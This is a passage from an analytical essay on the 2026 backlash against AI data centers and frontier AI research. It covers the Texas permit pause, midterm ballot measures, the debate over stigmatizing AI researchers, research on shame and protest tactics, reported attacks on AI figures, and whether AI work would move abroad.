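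Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus in Loudoun County, Virginia, where it planned four data center buildings. The county has about 233 such buildings and gets roughly 39 percent of its budget from taxing them. After residents objected to the plan, Amazon promised never to build data centers on the land and to let most of it become housing and shops. It also gave the county 25 acres and $5 million, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which draws on *The Washington Post*. A day later, President Trump urged developers to pay communities a "dividend" to win their support.

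### What happened to the Texas pause?

Texas is the most important test because it has about a quarter of the American data center capacity due to open by 2030. Companies had asked to connect projects to its main grid that would use 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), more than five times the grid's record demand. State officials doubted that companies would build most of them.

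On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had welcomed the industry, ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). On September 21 he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for these projects until the audit was done. According to the National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026), he wanted to require data centers to pay for the power lines and equipment they needed, keep those costs off residents' bills and report their water use. He also proposed phasing out some of their tax breaks.

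The agency resumed reviewing permits on November 16, ending an eight-week halt. Its first new permit appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The agency said it had been told the audit was complete, but the grid operator had published no findings. Kern wrote in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase Project* (2026) that the reports were not due until December 10, and concluded that the boom was "being renegotiated" in public.

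Construction already under way continued. In September, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings at a huge campus in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI. The halt therefore mainly threatened computing power that companies would have needed in later years.

### What did the November elections change?

Despite his pause, Abbott lost on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised an immediate moratorium on data centers until legislators could write stricter rules. Texas had not elected a Democratic governor in more than thirty years. Georgia also elected a Democrat who had campaigned partly on a moratorium, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

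Voters in ten states also decided local measures on data centers. Ballotpedia counted 41 measures and found that voters sided against the industry in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Other trackers counted up to 47. The measures ranged from advisory votes and limits on energy use to outright bans, which the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard approved with 76 and 77 percent of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

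These were lopsided results in small places. In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues counted about 266,000 votes across all the measures, an average of fewer than 6,000 per measure. They write for an advocacy group, but their total makes the vote look less like a national referendum than some headlines did.

The effect on the larger races is harder to judge. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though people often call an issue important when a pollster names it. In a Marquette poll, Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centers but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, which fits AI's low place in David Shor's earlier ranking.

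Something close to a stigma appeared in Ohio's Senate race. Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", and Brown won. In a Pew survey cited by FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), 58 percent of Americans disliked politicians who supported building data centers near their homes. In Link and Phelan's terms, Brown gave Husted a label that many people already disliked, and voters had the power to punish Husted for it. But Husted was a politician who had supported data centers, not an AI developer.

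### Are people asking for better terms?

Canvassers heard mostly practical complaints. Jamil Davis, who organized Black voters in northern Florida, said in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that people brought up utility bills and data centers "almost every time". Others objected to pollution and to the industry's practice of building in Black neighborhoods. Matthew Rodriguez, a community organizer in Texas, said in Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) that rural voters resented officials who closed schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centers. Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers may cost $3.3 billion, and the state's new senator, James Talarico, wants to end it.

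A company with enough money can resolve nearly all of these complaints. It can build its own power plant, recycle its cooling water and pay full taxes. A resident who objected only to her electricity bill would then have no reason to oppose the data center, even if the company used it to train a superintelligence. Governor Hinojosa's moratorium would also end once Texas had stricter rules.

Some opponents will not bargain, however. The voters of Urbana and Hubbard asked for no data centers at all, and Loudoun County turned one down even though the county depends on the industry's taxes. Practical complaints have also united people with opposing politics. Chris Borick, a political scientist in Pennsylvania, said that Trump's supporters and liberals stand side by side at local meetings. A campaign about superintelligence would probably have more trouble drawing people to those meetings.

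Local opposition could slow AI without any stigma on researchers. Slade and her colleagues estimate that 41 percent of the American data centers awaiting construction are in states whose newly elected governors support a moratorium. If the country's computing power for AI would otherwise double in a year, and moratoriums blocked 41 percent of the addition, it would grow to only 1.59 times its starting level. It would then need about four more months at the original growth rate to finish doubling. In the earlier example, a delay of that length required half of all researchers to refuse to work at a company.

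The real delay would probably be shorter. Legislators may not agree to the moratoriums, projects can move to other states or countries, and many data centers serve ordinary websites and video streaming. AI companies could also prioritize their most important training runs on the computers they already have and make their customers wait.

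## Can the stigma be kept on its target?

Advocates of stigmatizing frontier AI disagree about the target, whereas opponents of a data center have an obvious one, a building that the town council can reject. Some advocates want people to condemn the researchers, and others only what the researchers do. Advocates also may not be able to control the public anger they stir up, which could encourage violence or push AI development toward people who don't care what the critics think.

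### Evil work or evil people?

When Miller urged people in 2025 to call AI researchers evil, one critic agreed that the work is evil but objected to calling most researchers evil people. He argued that doing so ends the conversation and makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually. He cited a Talmud story in which Rabbi Meir prays for the death of hooligans who have been tormenting him, and his wife, Berurya, points out that the psalm he relies on asks for sins to cease, not sinners. The critic was still willing to tell researchers that their work is evil, and that anyone who ignores the experts' warnings will share the blame if everyone dies. The only people he would call evil were a few prominent figures and anyone who, on reflection, favors human extinction.

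Miller accepted that his approach would close off conversation, because he thought a decade of polite persuasion had failed. He also thought the companies paid people enough to ignore their own doubts, and that each of them was therefore to blame.

At most, this shows that politeness failed, not that condemnation would work better. Another participant, who had protested outside the companies' offices, was afraid of being wrong. A critic who wrongly calls someone evil can't simply take it back, as he could a mistaken claim about a technology, because he has already told others to shun her and owes her more than an apology. Miller acknowledged the risk but thought critics should take it.

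The critic's distinction is probably more accurate, since most AI researchers would do no unusual harm in another job. But they may not feel the difference. An engineer told that he is contributing to the worst atrocity in history will take little comfort in hearing that this doesn't settle whether he is a bad person. Stigma also deters people partly because they expect others to think less of them, so condemnation that spared the workers would probably deter fewer recruits.

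A critic can avoid the problem by attacking particular decisions. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, objected that Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to prove that no milder measure would work before halting a model's training. An Anthropic employee can agree with this objection without condemning herself, and the company can change the provision.

### Does shame change people?

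Psychologists distinguish guilt, feeling bad about something one did, from shame, feeling bad about who one is. In *Two Faces of Shame* (2014), June Tangney, Jeffrey Stuewig and Andres Martinez measured how prone 476 jail inmates were to each feeling and looked at who reoffended in the year after release. Inmates prone to guilt reoffended less. Proneness to shame made no overall difference, apparently because it led many inmates to blame other people, and those who did reoffended more, while shame without blame seemed to hold people back. AI researchers who feel shame can always blame a rival company. However, the study measured the inmates' temperament and did not test what happens when someone shames them.

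Field experiments have tested public exposure directly. Before a 2006 primary election in Michigan, the political scientists Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent some households a letter showing which of their neighbors had voted in earlier elections, and promised to send an updated list afterward. Turnout was 37.8 percent among people who got this letter and 29.7 percent among people who got none. That is a very large effect for one letter, but voting takes little time and nearly everyone agrees it is a duty.

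Shame may work less well when people have more to lose. In *Shaming Tax Delinquents* (2018), Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Ugo Troiano wrote to 34,344 people in three states who owed taxes, and varied what the letters said. Among people who owed less than $2,500, more paid when their debt was made more visible to others, but this had no significant effect on those who owed more. An AI researcher who would have to give up $1.5 million a year is more like those with the larger debts.

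People can also turn against those who judge them. Julia Minson and Benoît Monin asked meat-eaters what words they associated with vegetarians, and 47 percent gave at least one negative word. In a second experiment, participants rated vegetarians worse if they had first thought about how vegetarians would judge their morals. Both samples were small. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2020) tested a gentler approach in field experiments in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters about unauthorized immigrants or transgender people. Canvassers who listened without judging and exchanged personal stories reduced voters' hostility for at least four months, while arguments alone had no detectable effect. The change was only about 0.08 standard deviations, and the voters gave nothing up by changing their minds. Still, the result supports the approach in PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create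 the conditions for an AI pause* over Miller's.

Miller wants to offer researchers a way back, but only after months of the worst ostracism they have ever known. The criminologist John Braithwaite argued in *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989) that shaming reduces crime when a community condemns the act and then takes the offender back, but increases it when the community casts him out. Experimenters in Canberra later randomly assigned offenders to court or to meetings, based on this idea, with their victims and supporters. Compared with court, the meetings prevented about 38 offenses a year for every 100 violent young offenders. But drunk drivers sent to the meetings reoffended slightly more than those sent to court, and young thieves reoffended about equally often in both groups. The meetings differed from court in many ways, so shame may not explain any of these results.

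Colin Leach and Atilla Cidam (2015) combined 90 samples and found that shame was linked to more efforts to do better when people could still repair the failure or their reputation, and to fewer when they couldn't. If that applies to AI researchers, critics should tell them from the start how they could regain respect.

### Is public shaming fair?

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects to shaming as a punishment even when it deters people. In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), she argued that ordinary punishment responds to an act and leaves the offender room to make amends, while public shaming marks the whole person as defective. She thought this violates people's equal dignity. She also warned that a government that invites the public to join in hands punishment to a mob, which does not weigh evidence or keep the penalty proportionate.

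Nussbaum was writing mainly about court-imposed penalties, such as making an offender carry a sign. Private shaming has even fewer safeguards, with no trial, appeal or end date, although nobody has a right to an acquaintance's company. It can also hurt bystanders. In his 2023 forecast, Miller imagined daycare centers and private schools turning away AI researchers' children.

Public health experts have argued over the same question about smokers. Ronald Bayer (2008) held that officials should not rule out stigma if it would save many lives. Scott Burris replied that stigma is a cruel means of control and that governments can regulate behavior without teaching people to despise anyone. Another objection is that smoking is now much more common among poor Americans than rich ones, so the stigma adds to the troubles of people who are already disadvantaged. This objection is much weaker for AI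 researchers, who are mostly well paid and could find other work, though it still applies to low-paid staff such as cleaners.

Defenders of social sanctions reply that communities have always used them to restrain harm, especially where no law applies. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied villages that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations. The villages whose systems lasted usually punished first offenses lightly and repeat offenses more heavily. Jennifer Jacquet, in *Is Shame Necessary?* (2015), defends shaming as a tool against powerful companies that the law doesn't reach. Frontier AI companies fit that description fairly well. But Ostrom's villagers had agreed on their rules, while Americans have not agreed on a rule against building frontier AI. The villages also started with mild penalties, nearly the opposite of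 what Miller proposes.

### Attacks and threats in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a cofounder of Stop AI was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he had allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI removed him. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reproduces a statement from PauseAI US that its volunteers must sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law.

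On April 6, 2026, a man fired 13 shots at the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data center, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS" (Abrams, *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, 2026). Four days later, a 20-year-old Texan allegedly threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Neither attack injured anyone. Prosecutors charged the Texan with attempting to kill Altman and a security guard, and said he was carrying a document about "our impending extinction" (Newsmax, *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home*, 2026).

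Two days after the firebombing, there was gunfire at Altman's home. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, the authorities attributed the firebombing to hatred of AI, but the motive for the shooting is less clear. All three suspects in the two attacks pleaded not guilty. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the mental health of the Texan accused of the firebombing came up at a hearing in July.

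Not every threat is serious. Digital Journal's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) describes a man who, frustrated by Claude's answers, told it he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters, apparently as a joke.

In April, Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of AI-related violence. By June, Abrams thought that anti-technology violence was accelerating, but one of her examples, a foiled plot against an event at the White House, was only weakly connected to AI. The incidents have been too few, and their motives too varied, to show who is right.

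The companies have become more careful. The Chinese-language *World Journal*, relaying the *New York Post*, reports that OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office and that Anthropic disclosed $2.7 million of spending on personal security. The companies worry most about spies. The father of an Anthropic employee said his son couldn't tell whom to trust at parties or on dates because people were interested in his employer and his wealth, a problem that comes from too much prestige rather than from stigma.

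### Did the campaigners' warnings contribute?

The main campaign groups immediately condemned the April attack on Altman. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said that the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None had explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. He had never held a role in the group or attended its events. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and had stopped posting after being told it would. The head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

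*Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reported that some people in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring the attack. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticized them, said that predictions of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause. PauseAI argued that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because frightened people who act alone have nobody to urge restraint.

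The suspect's history does not show which of these views is right. If the charges are true, he had found groups that urged restraint, and they did not stop him. But nobody can count the people such groups have calmed down.

Research on political language gives some reason for caution. In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe found that even mild metaphors of fighting increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. He did not test whether the metaphors led to violent acts. Miller has used much harsher language, calling the people building AI traitors to their species.

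Miller opposes violence, and in 2023 he wanted "just the right amount" of stigma. The reader who doubted that anyone could calibrate public anger also didn't think it desirable to try. He thought AI's critics were already too afraid of acting rashly, while the people racing to build AI had no such scruples. He also thought that the guilt for a violent act belongs to the person who commits it, not to people whose posts the attacker might have read.

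The reader may be right about guilt, but campaigners still have to consider what is likely to happen. They can influence how angry people are on average, but violence depends on the few who are angriest. If a campaign persuaded 50 million people and one in 10 million of them turned violent, there would be five attackers. Miller's own forecast also went well beyond a safe amount of stigma, since he imagined that police and bodyguards might find AI researchers too disgusting to protect.

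### Do extremists help or hurt a movement?

Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg described fictional animal-rights and climate groups to 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate group more if another group in the same movement used radical tactics, because the moderates then seemed more reasonable. Earlier experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme tactics reduced support for the group that used them. So Miller's denunciations could make a group like PauseAI seem more reasonable while reducing support for his own faction.

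The evidence on actual violence is more discouraging. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government or win territory. Armed groups fighting alongside a campaign did not make it more likely to succeed. Campaigns with such groups tended to have fewer participants, and smaller campaigns failed more often. Omar Wasow (2020) found that nonviolent civil rights protests in the 1960s increased the Democratic vote in nearby counties, while violent ones pushed white voters toward the Republicans. An attack can also give the authorities a reason to watch peaceful critics. Abrams reports that police had begun monitoring local opponents of data centers as a possible security threat.

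Campaigns against the researchers behind a technology have a close precedent, though one participant in the 2025 exchange thought they were largely untested. From 1999, animal-rights activists campaigned against Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals. They pressed its banks, insurers and suppliers to drop it, and some harassed its staff. In 2001 attackers beat its managing director outside his home.

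The pressure worked on many suppliers. Huntingdon's bank dropped it, and the New York Stock Exchange postponed listing its shares in 2005. But the Bank of England gave Huntingdon an account, and the company moved its legal home to the United States. Parliament passed a law to protect animal research companies, and courts sent leading activists to prison. Huntingdon kept testing on animals. The campaign came close to what Miller imagined for AI suppliers, but its violence gave the government a strong reason to rescue the company.

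### Where would the work go?

Like Huntingdon, AI companies or their rivals might carry on wherever critics have less influence. In 2018, for example, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google did not renew its contract. The program continued, and Palantir, a data company that welcomed military contracts, took over much of the work. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025.

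Displacement can take time, however. In 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated that American output in the field then fell 35 to 40 percent below expected levels. Most of the shortfall came in the first few years, and scientists at elite universities or with foreign partners led the recovery. If AI is near a dangerous threshold, even a delay of a few years could be valuable.

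AI companies could also work more secretly by keeping their best models for internal use. Wright reports that the employees who spoke to Axios in November were already worried mainly about unreleased models. But a company that sells nothing new will struggle to pay for its next model, and it cannot easily hide a data center that uses as much electricity as a city.

Governments could take over some of the work. The Justice Department has argued that xAI is "vital" to national security, according to Abrams, and weapons scientists at Livermore worked for decades despite protests at the gates. But the American government mostly buys AI from companies and can't pay most of its employees much more than $200,000 a year. A military program would need the companies' researchers and data centers, so a stigma that had already weakened the companies would weaken the program too, at least at first.

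The objection politicians raise most often is China. AI executives and Trump argue that if the United States doesn't build superintelligence, China will. An American stigma would probably send few researchers to China. The greater worry is that Chinese companies would keep going while American ones slowed down. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. In the earlier example, the refusal of a fifth of researchers caused a six-week delay, which would use up about a fifth of that lead. A year's delay would use up all of it if Chinese companies kept their pace.

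If American AI developers slowed down, Chinese developers might slow down too, because their progress depends partly on American models. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had trained their models on large numbers of Claude's answers. Chinese developers also need advanced chips, whose export the United States restricts.

People who doubt that AI work would move elsewhere point to its scale. Unlike a cloning clinic, which needs a few rooms, a frontier model needs enormous numbers of chips that only a handful of factories can make. A small group of outcasts could not build such a model in secret today.

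But that advantage shrinks over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,600 in four years. Scale might keep the work from moving for a few years, but a stigma would have to produce laws or safer methods within that time.

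### A badge of honor

Wright reports that after Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "HOAX" that would only weaken the United States against China. If Trump's supporters come to see hostility to AI as a Democratic cause, they could admire AI researchers because the other side holds them in contempt.

Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula concluded in *Party Cues in the News* (2021) that Republicans became more skeptical of climate science partly in reaction to what prominent Democrats said about it in the news. A Democratic politician who attacks AI researchers could likewise make some Republicans like those researchers more.

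A boycott can have the same effect. In 2020 the chief executive of the food company Goya praised Trump, and critics called for a boycott. Trump's supporters responded by buying Goya's products. Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu (2023) found that sales rose by 22 percent, and that first-time buyers came disproportionately from heavily Republican counties. But this increase, too, was short-lived and disappeared within three weeks.

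AI does not yet divide Americans by party as sharply as climate change does. More than half of Republicans told AP-NORC in September that AI was developing too fast, even though their party's leader did not want to slow it down. Miller has also tried to win over conservatives, and spoke against superintelligence at the 2025 National Conservatism Conference. Religious conservatives and labor organizers could both discourage their children from working at OpenAI, even if they agree on little else.
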